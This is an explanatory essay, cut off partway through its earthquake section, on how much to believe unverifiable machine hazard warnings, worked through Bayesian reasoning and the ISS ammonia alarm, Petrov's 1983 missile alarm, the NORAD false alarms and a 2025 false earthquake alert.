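# Acting on machine warnings of hazards that no one can inspect

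## How to reason about a warning nobody can check

Automated systems monitor many places that people cannot reach in time, or at all, such as orbit, the surface of Mars or the mountainside ahead of an aircraft in cloud. When such a system reports that a specific danger exists or is about to arise, the report is a hazard claim, and somebody has to decide how far to believe it before anyone can check. Some of these systems are simple electronics with a fixed trigger level, while others are AI models whose workings even their developers cannot follow. The same few rules of probability apply to both, and nine cases, beginning with the Soviet missile alarm of 1983, show how different parts of those rules can be hard to apply.

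An alarm on the International Space Station in 2015 illustrates most of the problem. It went off in the US segment at about 4 a.m. US Eastern time on 14 January, when readings showed rising pressure in a loop of cooling water. The water carries heat from the station's electronics to ammonia, which flows through radiators outside the hull, so rising pressure in the water can mean that ammonia, which is poisonous, has leaked in. Three hours later, according to NASA's *Space Station Update* (2015), controllers still did not know whether the cause was a leak, a faulty sensor or a fault in a box that relays data and commands around the station. By then the three astronauts in the US segment had shut themselves into the Russian segment with the three cosmonauts. To go back and look, they would have had to open a hatch to air that might poison them.

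Controllers had three separate questions to answer: whether there was ammonia in the cabin, how strongly to believe there was on the basis of a pressure reading, and what the crew should do in the meantime. There turned out to be no leak, but that does not show that the evacuation was a mistake. A claim that turns out to be false can still have deserved some belief at the time, and even a little belief in a leak can be reason enough to close a hatch.

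### What one warning is worth

A sensor turns a physical quantity, here water pressure, into a signal. A monitoring system applies a rule to the signal and either warns or does not. It can go wrong by warning when there is no danger (a false alarm) or by not warning when there is danger (a miss).

How much a warning should move belief depends on three numbers. The base rate is how often the danger occurs in situations of this kind, before anyone counts the warning. The detection rate is the share of real dangers that set the warning off, and the false alarm rate is the share of safe situations that set it off too. Bayes' rule combines them, and it is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. In the form that the University of Dundee's *Bayes' rule* gives:

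odds after the warning = likelihood ratio × odds before the warning

The likelihood ratio is the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate. It measures how many times more probable the warning is if the danger is real than if it is not.

If a danger is present in 1 of every 1,000 situations, the odds of danger before any warning are 1 to 999. Suppose a warning system catches 90% of real dangers and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe situations. Its likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90. Multiplying the initial odds by 90 gives odds of 90 to 999 after a warning, a probability of 90 / 1,089, or about 8%.

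Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 100,000 situations, 100 contain the danger, and 90 of those produce a warning. The other 99,900 are safe, but 1% of them, 999, also produce a warning. That makes 1,089 situations with a warning, of which only 90 are dangerous.

A 1% false alarm rate means that 1% of safe situations trigger a warning. Many people would take it to mean that a warning is 99% certain, but here 92% of warnings turn out false because the base rate of the danger is low. For remote places, the base rate is often the least certain of the three numbers in the calculation. If the danger were present in 1 of 100 situations and nothing else changed, the same warning would mean about a 48% probability of danger.

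### The same warning again

Repeated warnings are sometimes stronger evidence of danger than a single warning. Suppose that a real danger, once detected, keeps triggering the warning, so that the chance of *n* warnings in a row is 0.9 for any *n*. Suppose also that false alarms are independent of one another, so that the chance of *n* in a row is 0.01ⁿ. For two warnings, the likelihood ratio is then 0.9 / 0.0001 = 9,000. The odds of danger become 9,000 to 999, and its probability rises from 8% after one warning to 90% after two.

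The second assumption is doing nearly all the work there, and it is usually wrong. Sensors stick and relay boxes latch onto bad values. So add a probability of 0.002 that the system has a standing fault, one that triggers the warning every time whether or not there is any danger. Now:

chance of *n* warnings without a danger = 0.002 + 0.998 × 0.01ⁿ

As *n* grows, the second term vanishes and the first stays where it is. The likelihood ratio can never exceed about 0.9 / 0.002 = 450. The odds can never exceed 450 / 999 = 0.45, and the probability can never exceed 0.45 / 1.45, or about 31%. (A standing fault would also trigger the warning during a real danger that the system would otherwise miss, but this changes 0.9 to 0.9002.)

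| Warnings in a row | Probability of danger, independent errors | Probability of danger, with a 0.002 chance of a standing fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 7.0% |
| 2 | 90% | 30% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 31% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 31% |

The ceiling is easier to understand by counting cases. Of a million situations, 1,000 contain the danger, and the system catches 900 of those. The other 999,000 are safe, but 0.2% of them, 1,998, have the standing fault, which triggers a false alarm every time. Repeating the check quickly eliminates the accidental false alarms, but it can't distinguish the 900 real dangers from the 1,998 standing faults. However many times the warning repeats, the probability that the danger is real can't rise above 900 in 2,898, or about 31%.

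More agreement between witnesses can even lower confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses a police line-up with a small chance that something about the procedure steers every witness towards the suspect. With even odds of guilt beforehand and a 1% chance of such a bias, no number of unanimous witnesses raises the probability of guilt to 95%. If the bias affects only one line-up in ten thousand, confidence peaks at five witnesses and then falls, and ten in agreement are weaker evidence than three. Confidence falls because honest witnesses make mistakes. In the paper's figures, a witness in an unbiased line-up picks out a guilty suspect only about half the time, so the longer the unanimous run, the more likely it is that the line-up was biased.

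The same thing happens to the monitoring system if a real danger has only a 90% chance of triggering each reading. The probability of danger then peaks at 28% after two warnings and drops to about 6% after twenty, because a working sensor would probably have missed at least once by then. Whether continued warnings leave the probability level or lower it therefore depends on how a working sensor behaves when the danger is real, which engineers can often find out in advance.

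### What breaks the ceiling

Evidence can help only if it would differ between a fault and a real danger. One way to get such evidence is to try to clear the fault. If restarting the equipment clears 95% of standing faults, and the warning continues after a restart, the chance of a persisting fault drops from 0.002 to 0.0001, and the ceiling on the probability that the danger is real rises from 31% to 90%.

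The other way is to get independent evidence, whose errors don't share a cause with those of the first warning. One reading from a second device of the same modest quality, with its own sensor, wiring and software, is more informative than a thousand from the first. A warning from the second device has a likelihood ratio of 90, so it raises the probability from 31% to about 98%. If the device stays silent, the probability drops to about 4%.

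But a second device may not be independent of the first. The IAEA, the international nuclear agency, defines common-cause failures as multiple component failures with shared root causes. For warnings, a common-cause fault is one defect that makes several sensors, or repeated readings, wrong together. The first Ariane 5 rocket carried two inertial reference systems, which measure the rocket's attitude and movement, so that one could take over if the other failed. They had identical hardware and software. ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996) records that both failed at once on 4 June 1996, about 36 seconds after ignition began. The rocket veered off course and broke up.

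On the space station, the rise in cabin pressure that seemed to be independent evidence of an ammonia leak was probably an effect of the response to the alarm. According to CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015), controllers found the first readings confusing and briefly called the evacuation off. Then they saw a slight rise in cabin air pressure, which is a much better sign of a leak into the station, and sent the crew back to the Russian segment. "It looked like a no-kidding pressure increase," said the programme manager, Mike Suffredini. After studying the data, engineers came to suspect that shutting down equipment in response to the alarm had changed the pressure, so the alarm and the pressure rise may have had the same underlying cause. NASASpaceflight's *ISS ammonia leak alarm suspected as false sensor indication* (2015) transcribes an exchange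 in which the spacecraft communicator, Jim Kelly, had suggested to the crew that sensor problems, relays and thermal effects might have combined to imitate a classic leak.

### When the repeating system is an AI model

Language models often repeat their errors when asked again, so a consistent answer is weaker evidence of a correct one than users often assume. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026) put financial exam questions to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, then asked again with the wording, the order of the options or the language changed. Across these variants, 60% of the wrong answers and about 93% of the right ones were highly consistent, which gives consistency a likelihood ratio of only about 1.5 in favour of a right answer.

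This ratio comes from exam questions and will differ elsewhere. As a rough guide, though, multiplying the odds after one warning by 1.5 raises the probability from 8% to 12%, whereas independent errors would have raised it to 90%. Inconsistency was more informative, since it was about five times as common among wrong answers (about 40%) as among right ones (about 7%). Even so, two thirds of the inconsistent answers were right, because the models got most questions right.

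Older models show the same weakness. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, looked at hard science questions on which GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and that answer was wrong 48% of the time. *Too Consistent to Detect*, the 2025 study that *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) denotes, is where the term "self-consistent error" for this kind of mistake was

 born. Its experiments found that inconsistent errors become rarer as models grow larger, while self-consistent ones stay as common or become more so.

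Step-by-step reasoning seems to make a model more likely to repeat the same wrong answer. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off and measured how often two separate wrong answers to a question matched. The rate was higher with reasoning in all ten comparisons, rising, for example, from 0.38 to 0.51 for the smaller model on a set of mathematics problems. The models were wrong less often with reasoning on, but when they were wrong, asking again was less likely to reveal it.

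Asking a different model is better, but by less than one would hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share errors, and share more of them when they are accurate or come from the same developer. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the arithmetic. If two systems have false alarm rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

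chance that both are wrong together = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two models each have a false alarm rate of 1% and their false alarms are uncorrelated, both will give a false alarm 0.01% of the time. With a correlation of 0.25, about the correlation measured between models' written verdicts, this rises to 0.26%, or 26 times as often. Two warnings would then leave the probability of danger at roughly a quarter.

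Gorbett and colleagues also describe checking a model, without knowing the truth, by asking it about a claim and its opposite separately. If the model accepts both "there is ammonia in the cabin" and "the cabin is free of ammonia", at least one answer is wrong. The check cannot catch a model that accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because those answers are as consistent with each other as correct ones.

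### Checking the claim and checking its source

Eleven hours after the alarm, the astronauts went back into the US segment in protective masks and tested the air. *NASA ISS On-Orbit Status 14 January 2015* (Boucher, 2015) reproduces the agency's report that they found no sign of ammonia. This was the first direct check for the danger. Until then, engineers had checked only the source of the warning. They had downloaded data from the suspect relay box, switched the box off and on again, and seen its readings return to normal.

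Checking a source changes how far its warning can be trusted, but does not show directly whether the danger exists. Proving that a sensor is broken returns the probability of danger to the base rate, not to zero. Even a sensor that is proved to work can still give ordinary false alarms.

The station's engineers could at least trace the warning back through the equipment. The path from an observation to the claim based on it is the claim's provenance. Users of an opaque system cannot follow how it got from its inputs to its judgment. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) starts from the philosopher Paul Humphreys' stricter definition, under which a process is opaque to anyone who does not know every part of it that matters for justifying the result. Almost any large computation is opaque by that standard, and Humphreys concluded that people would have to look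 outside the computation for reasons to trust it.

The obvious evidence to consider is the system's track record, the known share of its past warnings that proved right in comparable conditions. The chapter *Beyond transparency* (2025) defends a broader standard, under which belief in an algorithm's output is justified if its outputs are usually true and its makers specified, coded and maintained it under a variety of outside checks on its reliability.

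Duede (2022) argues in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence* that past accuracy alone cannot justify relying on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI models. Nobody yet understands well when such models will cope with new conditions, and models that score equally well in testing can behave very differently in use. The objection is strongest for remote hazards, where conditions are often new and the outcomes of past warnings may never be known. The problem is worse when hazards are rare. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, a thousand monitored situations yield about ten false alarms and one real danger, so operators learn the false alarm rate fairly soon but learn almost nothing about the detection rate.

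Software with a good record can fail in new conditions, as it did on Ariane 5. Durán recounts that the rocket's reference system reused software that had worked on Ariane 4. Ariane 5's horizontal velocity produced a number too large for the space the software allotted to it.

### When to act without being sure

Suppose a protective action costs C, whether or not the danger is real, and prevents a loss L if it is. With a probability of danger *p*, acting saves *p* × L on average. It is worth its cost when *p* × L is greater than C, or:

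act when *p* > C / L

This ratio is the action threshold. Weather forecasters have used the rule for decades, and *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses* (Stephenson, 2025) derives from it a requirement for the warning system. For a danger rarer than the threshold, acting on warnings is better than never acting only if the likelihood ratio exceeds the threshold divided by the base rate, with both expressed as odds. If protection costs a tenth of the loss and the danger comes once in 30 days, the likelihood ratio must exceed about 3.2. If the danger comes once in 1,000 days, it must exceed 111, so the system in the worked example, with a likelihood ratio of 90, falls short.

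On the station, sheltering did little harm compared with the loss it could prevent. If the harm is 1 unit and the loss is 100 (the figures are invented), sheltering is worthwhile whenever the chance of a leak is above 1%. After a single warning, that chance is 8%. The crew would shelter about twelve times for every real leak, losing 12 units to prevent a loss of 100.

The station's design allowed controllers to vent the ammonia overboard, but equipment on that loop would then have had to stay off until repairs and a refill. We can score that loss at 20. With the crew already behind a hatch, venting could prevent only the remaining damage, say 50, so the threshold for venting is 40%. That is above the 31% ceiling, so on these numbers no amount of repetition from the same alarm could justify venting. Controllers would first need a restart, a second instrument or an air sample.

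Sheltering needs less evidence partly because it is reversible. The losses stop growing once better information arrives, and the crew lost about a day's research. With an irreversible action, the full loss comes at once, and the crew can't choose differently an hour later. Reversible actions must still leave the evidence readable, which the power-down on the station apparently did not.

The threshold rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, which is not always what people want. Stephenson also worked out which setting of a warning system best limits the rare, very bad totals. In the example, the best false alarm rate on average was 0.08, but the best one for limiting extreme losses was 0.23. Someone who could not survive the loss has reason to act on warnings with a probability below C / L and accept more false alarms.

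## The Soviet missile alarm of 1983

Accepting more false alarms to avoid missing a fatal hazard makes sense only if people can survive the false alarms, and in nuclear missile warning they may not. A government that launches missiles in response to a false alarm starts the war it feared, though ignoring a real attack may leave it unable to retaliate.

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches within a few minutes, and the screens showed the reliability of the alert as "highest". Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm. The system was conventional automation, in which a computer ran signals from heat sensors through a fixed series of checks. All five reports came from the same satellite, so the main question is how much repetition and a high reliability rating add to evidence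 from a single source.

### From heat to a launch report

Ground radar cannot detect an approaching missile until it rises above the horizon. This gave Soviet leaders at most 15 minutes to decide what to do, according to *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000). Satellites that could detect a missile at launch would extend that to perhaps 30 minutes.

The satellite system was called Oko, Russian for "eye". According to Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, each satellite carried a telescope with a mirror about 50 cm across and an infrared sensor that could detect a burning rocket motor against black space but not against the Earth's surface. The satellites therefore followed elongated orbits and viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle, close to the edge of the Earth's disc, where a rising missile would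 soon have space behind it. At that angle, sunlight reflected from the ground also passed through a great deal of air, which absorbed much of it.

The images went straight to Serpukhov-15, a secret control station south of Moscow. *Nuclear War* (Libak, 2004), an interview with Petrov, describes how a computer there called the M-10 worked out the missile's type, course and speed, and when and where it would land. Operators could also watch for the missile themselves on monitors, where a launch looked like a bright funnel that grew longer until it disappeared behind the curve of the Earth. Petrov, an engineer who had written the instructions for the technical staff, had seen many American test launches on these monitors. He was on duty that night only because he was standing in for a friend.

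### The night of 26 September

Nearly everything known about the next half hour comes from Petrov, who said nothing in public for ten years and then told the story many times. His accounts differ in places, but the outline is fairly stable. Shortly after midnight a siren went off and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". In the account he gave to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the siren sounded again a minute later for a second missile, then for a third, fourth and fifth, and the computers changed their message from "launch" to "missile strike".

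The alert had already gone up the chain automatically. Petrov told Libak that when he telephoned the duty officer at the early-warning headquarters, the officer could see it too and told him to take it easy and do his job. Petrov remembered the launch site on his map as a base on the American east coast, but Forden and colleagues put it at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana.

According to a note printed with *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), which draws on his interview with the Washington Post, Petrov made his decision less than five minutes after the alert began, and it was largely a guess. He then reported a system malfunction. His superiors already had the alarm, although some versions of the story say he kept it from them, and he added his judgment that it was false. Twenty-three minutes later nothing had hit the Soviet Union, and he knew the alarm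 had been false.

### Why the reports repeated

Forden and colleagues worked out the likely cause from the positions of the satellite, the missile field and the sun. The satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 km up. When the alarm sounded, a line from the satellite through Malmstrom would have led to the sun. Engineers had chosen this grazing view to keep sunlight out of the sensor, but it allowed high clouds over Montana, if there were any, to reflect sunlight forward to the satellite at a very shallow angle. Clouds normally scatter light in every direction, but in this alignment, which occurs near the autumn equinox, they could act as mirrors and send the sensor many times more light than usual. High clouds also have less air above them to absorb the light.

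This also explains why the warnings repeated. As the geometry shifted, different clouds began to reflect sunlight, and the computer counted each new flash as another launch. All five reports had a single cause, so more reports would have added very little evidence while the sun, the clouds and the satellite stayed roughly in line. The ceiling on how much persistent warnings can show applies here too, although the sensor was in an unlucky position rather than broken.

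The diagnosis is an inference, and Forden and colleagues call the clouds a guess, but other evidence fits it. Podvig's history attributes the false alarm to software that could not handle reflections of the sun. Petrov told Shuster (2017), in *Stanislav Petrov, the Russian Officer Who Averted a Nuclear War*, that a six-month investigation had reached the same conclusion, and he compared the effect to a child playing with a vanity mirror. In 1984 the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a fixed position over the Atlantic as a backup, so that two satellites would view the missile fields from very different angles and a reflection that blinded one would miss the other.

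### Petrov's reasons as evidence

For a danger this rare, it is easier to compare yearly rates than to guess the probability of an attack on a particular night. Suppose that a Soviet officer in 1983 put the chance of an American attack at 10% a year and expected the satellites to produce an alarm this serious by mistake once in ten years. A serious alarm would then be as likely to be real as false. Petrov often said that he had put the odds at 50-50. If the officer thought the chance of an attack was only 1% a year, the probability that the alarm was real would fall to about 9%. These invented figures show how much the answer depended on beliefs about the United States that could not come from satellite data. That month Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner, and Soviet leaders seem to have genuinely feared a surprise attack.

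Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm is that nobody starts a nuclear war with five missiles. An American first strike would have had to destroy as much of the Soviet arsenal as possible, which would take hundreds of missiles. If a real strike had a 5% chance of showing up as five launches or fewer in the opening minutes, and a fault had a 90% chance of doing so, the count on the screen would reduce even odds of an attack to 1 to 18, or a probability of about 5%.

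The argument has two weak points. Podvig's history shows that the Soviet system never covered all possible launches, so Oko might have seen only part of a larger attack. The five missiles could also have been real but launched by accident or without authority, not as a first strike. Full retaliation would have been a terrible mistake in that case too, so the small number was a reason to hold back even if the missiles were real.

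The newness of the system is also a good reason to doubt the alarm, though a less specific one. Oko had gone on combat duty only in 1982, after years of trouble. Of the first 13 satellites, launched between 1972 and 1979, only seven worked for more than 100 days. If an officer should have expected a serious false alarm every year instead of every ten years, the even odds in the example become odds of 1 to 10, or about a 9% probability of attack. But doubts about the equipment also weaken the argument from five missiles, because an unreliable system is more likely to miss most of a real attack.

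The lack of confirmation is harder to assess, because Petrov seems to have meant different things by it. In *Russian who ‘saved the world’ recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015), an Associated Press interview published by the Los Angeles Times, the missing confirmation is from ground radar. But radar could not have detected the missiles until roughly 15 minutes after launch, and Petrov decided within five. The radar screens would have been empty at that point whether or not an attack was under way, so the empty screens had a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not have changed anyone's mind. Ten minutes later, empty screens would have been close to decisive evidence that there was no attack.

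In Libak's interview, Petrov says he doubted the computer because nobody could see the funnel of flame from a launch on the monitors. The missing flame was evidence against the alarm, since he knew what a launch looked like and the crew would probably have seen at least one of five. The pictures were not fully independent of the alarm, because they came from the same satellite looking in the same direction. The line between day and night was also crossing the United States at the time, which may have made viewing difficult. But the visual check did bypass the software that was making the error. According to the BBC, the protocol treated the observers as a support service and required the decision to rest on the computer readouts.

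Petrov also told the BBC that he doubted the alert because it was too good. A detection had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he was not sure that a real one could have passed them all. The checks all used light from one telescope, so a bright enough reflection could have passed every one, and the "highest" rating was much weaker evidence than 29 separate confirmations. Whether passing every check counted against a launch, as he felt, depends on how often real missiles failed one, just as the unanimous witnesses in the police line-up are suspicious only if honest witnesses usually disagree.

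### Good judgment or luck

Petrov's conclusion was reasonable, but some of his reasons were much better than others, and he was also lucky. His strongest argument was that a real first strike would involve many more missiles than the five the system reported because of the clouds. If it had reported two hundred, the same reasoning would have suggested that the attack was real.

It is also unclear whether Petrov weighed the consequences of his report or only the reliability of the warning. He told Shuster in 2015 that he thought the chances were even and did not want to be the one responsible for starting a third world war. The same year he told the Associated Press that he'd had no time to think about that, and had considered only how reliable the computer's information was. The difference matters because, at even odds, the evidence alone does not settle what to report, and the choice depends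 on the consequences. Reporting a real attack as a false alarm would have deprived the leadership of some minutes of preparation before the radars picked up the missiles, while confirming an attack that was not happening would have pushed frightened leaders towards an irreversible step.

That supports advising against retaliation, which is not quite the same as reporting a malfunction. Someone who is 50% sure and reports a false alarm conveys more certainty than he has. "Five launches, one satellite, nothing on the monitors, radar can't tell us yet" would have given the next officer more information. Perhaps that is a lot to expect of a man with a siren sounding and a hundred people watching him.

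### How close it came to a launch

In popular accounts, only Petrov's report kept the alarm from leading to nuclear war. Shuster writes that if Petrov had confirmed the attack, the Soviet leadership would have launched while the reported American missiles were still in the air, and the BBC says retaliation would have been almost certain in the political climate of the time. Bruce Blair, an American specialist on nuclear command, told American television that it was the closest his country had come to accidental nuclear war.

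People who have studied the Soviet system tend to be more sceptical. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired major general and expert on Russia's strategic forces, told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for the radars in any case. Podvig argues that satellite warning had only a limited role in Soviet nuclear operations, partly because its coverage was incomplete. On a stronger version of this view, Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and retaliate with what survived, so an alarm could at most have produced a preliminary command making a later launch possible. No missiles would have been launched before nuclear weapons exploded on Soviet soil.

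The harshest account is *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), from the PIR Center, a Russian research organisation. It says that Petrov's duty was to pass the alarm on, that a higher centre would then have checked it against other sensors, and that his story changed from interview to interview. It also cites a letter from a retired lieutenant general, Vasily Lata, who says the satellites were still in trial operation and not yet connected to the system for ordering a response. If so, the danger was small. But Lata's letter does not settle the point, because Podvig dates the satellites' combat duty to 1982, and Forden and colleagues write that the Soviet Union had brought them into its command system that very year.

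The sceptics are probably right that Petrov's call would not have led directly to a launch even if he had reported a real attack. Several layers of command stood above him, and radar evidence would soon arrive. But for the first 15 minutes, commanders at every level were relying on the same satellite data, so the extra layers added less protection than they seem to. The real safeguard was the willingness to wait for radar, and the sceptics' case depends on how confident we can be that Yuri Andropov, who feared an American first strike, would have waited.

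### The American alarms of 1979 and 1980

The United States also had false alarms a few years earlier, but its sensors were working properly. On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a large-scale Soviet strike because a technician had put a training exercise tape into the live system. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without the president.

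Petrov's rule about five missiles would have been useless or even harmful here, because the exercise was designed to look like a full Soviet attack and did. A check of the sensors themselves exposed the false alarm. PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* notes that neither the radars nor the satellites showed any sign of an attack. The satellite data settled the matter in six minutes.

In June 1980 the fault was further along the chain, in equipment that passed NORAD's data to other command posts. To test the lines, this equipment constantly sent messages giving the number of incoming missiles, normally zero. A 47-cent chip failed and began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) reconstructs what followed on 3 June from several declassified accounts, which do not fully agree.

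| Time on 3 June | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:25 | Strategic Air Command's screen shows 2 submarine-launched missiles, then 200 |
| 02:27 | Bomber and tanker crews go to their aircraft and start engines |
| 02:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 02:29 | Crews shut down engines but stay aboard |
| 02:31 | The screen shows 2,020 land-based missiles |
| 02:37 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 submarine-launched missiles |
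| 02:39 | Command posts hold a conference call |
| 02:49 | The Pentagon's duty officer raises it to a threat assessment |
| 02:51 | The Pacific airborne command post takes off |
| 02:57 | The threat assessment ends |

At one point a screen showed that 220 missiles had already landed, which anyone in the room could have checked by listening for explosions. The command posts had conflicting information, and the numbers changed in ways that would not happen in a real attack. Within three minutes NORAD had found nothing on its sensors, yet the alarm lasted another half hour. Podvig sees no good explanation for raising the level of the conference at 02:49, when everyone on it already thought the data were false.

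The error recurred on 6 June, after NORAD had put its computers back in the same configuration to try to reproduce it. Strategic Air Command again sent crews to start their engines. According to a 1980 Pentagon text published by the National Security Archive, a research group that collects declassified documents, the bombers had to go on higher alert at any sign of attack, however unlikely, because they were vulnerable on the ground. Such a low threshold is defensible for a reversible step, though less so when the system's operators are trying to make it fail. TIME reported that Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that nobody would take an irretrievable step on ambiguous computer information.

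Harmless alarms were common. Podvig reports 1,500 to 2,000 missile conferences a year in 1979 and 1980, each set off by a real physical signal and none by an attack. Officers judged fewer than 100 a year to be a possible threat to North America. NORAD also estimated two or three computer and communications errors a year, but nobody recorded them before June 1980. On 28 May 1980, a fault caused a display to show thousands of missiles for six seconds. The officers who dismissed the display therefore had no written record of earlier errors to compare it with. The same fault sent crews to their bombers a week later.

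### Dual phenomenology

The check that ended the 1979 alarm is an American practice called dual phenomenology. Before treating a warning as an attack, officers seek confirmation from two kinds of sensor that work on different physical principles, usually infrared satellites and ground radar. The satellite detects heat from the rocket motor, and the radar detects radio waves reflected by the missile or its warheads. Sunlight on a cloud can look like a rocket's heat in the satellite data, but it produces no radar echo.

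Checking one warning system against another greatly reduces false alarms when their errors have separate causes. If satellites and radars each produced one serious false alarm a year, lasting ten minutes, and the alarms were independent, the two would overlap about once in 26,000 years. The National Security Archive's *New Information on False Missile Alerts and Threat Assessment Conference Calls, 1977-1980* reports that on 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo in Oregon registered an object from space as a submarine-launched missile, and a threat assessment conference followed. In a case like that, officers can check whether any satellite detected a launch.

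The main drawback of waiting for radar to confirm a satellite warning is the delay. For missiles fired from the other side of the world, it uses up about half of the 30 minutes that satellites were supposed to provide. A submarine close to the coast leaves much less time. Requiring both sensors also increases the chance of missing an attack. If each independently detects 90% of attacks, both will detect only 81%. A government worried about this can let one sensor trigger reversible precautions and require both for anything else, which is roughly what the Americans did with their bombers in 1980.

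Two good sensors can't help if a fault lies between them and the people reading the screens. The 1979 tape and the 1980 chip both produced warnings of attacks that no sensor had detected, and officers caught the errors because they could get the sensor data by another route. Agreement between sensors also can't show what a missile is for. In 1995 a Norwegian research rocket resembled a Trident missile launched from a submarine. The rocket was real, so better sensors would only have confirmed that it was there.

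Dvorkin said in 2015 that Russia's satellite system was not working at all and that the country relied entirely on radar. He did not think this frightened anyone much, but it left Russian officers with less time to assess a radar warning and no satellite data to check it against.

### AI in missile warning

The case for using AI here is largely the Pentagon's 1980 case for automation, which was that missiles fly too fast for people to combine the data from many sensors unaided. A trained model might do this faster than older software, and it might also recognise natural effects that engineers failed to write rules for. By 2000, as Forden and colleagues point out, the Russians had more than 15 years of recorded natural phenomena to draw on in designing future warning systems. A model could learn from such records what sunlight on clouds looks like.

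A model could not have learned this before 1983, however, and the next rare alignment may be missing from the records too. It would also have no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from. Developers would have to use test launches and simulations, so the model's detection rate would depend on how well they had imagined the attack. The false alarm rate would be easier to measure, but only if someone kept a record of the errors, which NORAD had not done.

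Governments have mostly addressed the narrower question of who decides to launch. Antony Blinken, as US Secretary of State, said that AI should not be "in the loop" or making decisions about the use of nuclear weapons. Podvig thinks this leaves out much of the problem, because the people who decide depend on information that computers have already processed. In June 1980, humans were in the loop at every command post. Direct data from satellites and radars showed them no attack, but they still gave a great deal of weight to random numbers on a screen.

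He asks what would have happened if the screen had shown an assessment from a sophisticated AI system. In 1980, a call to NORAD could in principle clear things up because NORAD could check its own sensors. The call might not help if NORAD did not know how the system had reached its assessment. A model that merged satellite and radar data into one assessment could make this worse by hiding whether the two agreed.

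Podvig suspects that AI may differ from older technology only in degree. He thinks the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it matter more, because officers who expect an attack at any minute will write their checklists and judge warnings accordingly. That seems right, but it makes access to the separate sensor readings more important, since an officer needs them to doubt the verdict on the screen. Podvig also suggests that it might have helped in 1980 if the checklist had let operators answer that they did not trust the machine and did not know why it was behaving that way.

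## The false earthquake alert of December 2025

On 4 December 2025, readings from five seismometers led an automated system to report a magnitude 5.9 earthquake in Nevada that did not happen, and people as far away as San Francisco received phone alerts telling them to take cover. Five separate seismometers ought to be much better evidence than the five launch reports that Petrov doubted, which all came from one satellite, but three of the five stations had gone wrong together.

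The system is ShakeAlert, which the US Geological Survey (USGS) runs with several universities to warn people in California, Oregon and Washington of earthquakes. People can't check a warning before acting on it, because strong shaking may be only seconds away.

### From ground motion to a phone

An earthquake sends out fast, fairly weak P-waves, followed by slower S-waves that do most of the damage. ShakeAlert detects the P-waves at the nearest stations and is designed to alert people before the S-waves arrive. It detects earthquakes that have already begun and does not predict them.

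A sudden jump in a station's signal counts as a trigger. An algorithm called EPIC then looks for triggers whose times and places fit a single earthquake. EPIC derives from an older program, ElarmS, which needed at least four stations with 0.2 seconds of data each, according to *Quantifying the Value of Real-time Geodetic Constraints for Earthquake Early Warning* (2019). It also accounted for how densely stations cover the area. The program works out a magnitude from the strength of the P-waves and each station's distance from the estimated source.

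EPIC is fast because it uses only the first four or five seconds of P-waves at any station. *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025) describes two slower algorithms that work alongside it. FinDer tracks a growing rupture by comparing the pattern of shaking with stored templates, and GFAST estimates magnitude from ground movement measured by satellite positioning receivers. Other software combines the estimates, forecasts the shaking at each place and issues a message if the results pass set thresholds.

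ShakeAlert uses conventional algorithms built from trigger rules, fitted formulas and templates. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1303* (2025) lists it as an AI system, but engineers can trace its mistakes through the data in a way that nobody can with a large neural network.

Phone companies, apps and the government's Wireless Emergency Alerts deliver the warning. The government alerts go out at magnitude 5.0 or above to areas where the system predicts at least light shaking. MyShake, an app from the University of California, Berkeley, uses a threshold of 4.5 and also covers areas of weak shaking. McGuire and colleagues report that MyShake alerts take 2 to 5 seconds to arrive, and that the government alerts took from 4 seconds to tens of seconds in a 2019 test. People need another 5 to 15 seconds to drop, take cover and hold on.

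No human approves an alert before it goes out. Staff are on watch around the clock, but they check the data afterward, as USGS's Jeff McGuire explained in FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025).

### Five stations and no earthquake

ShakeAlert issued its message at 8:07:09 a.m. Pacific time and placed the earthquake 23 km east of Carson City. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025) shows a forecast of moderate shaking in Carson City about 7 seconds later and light shaking in Reno about 12 seconds later.

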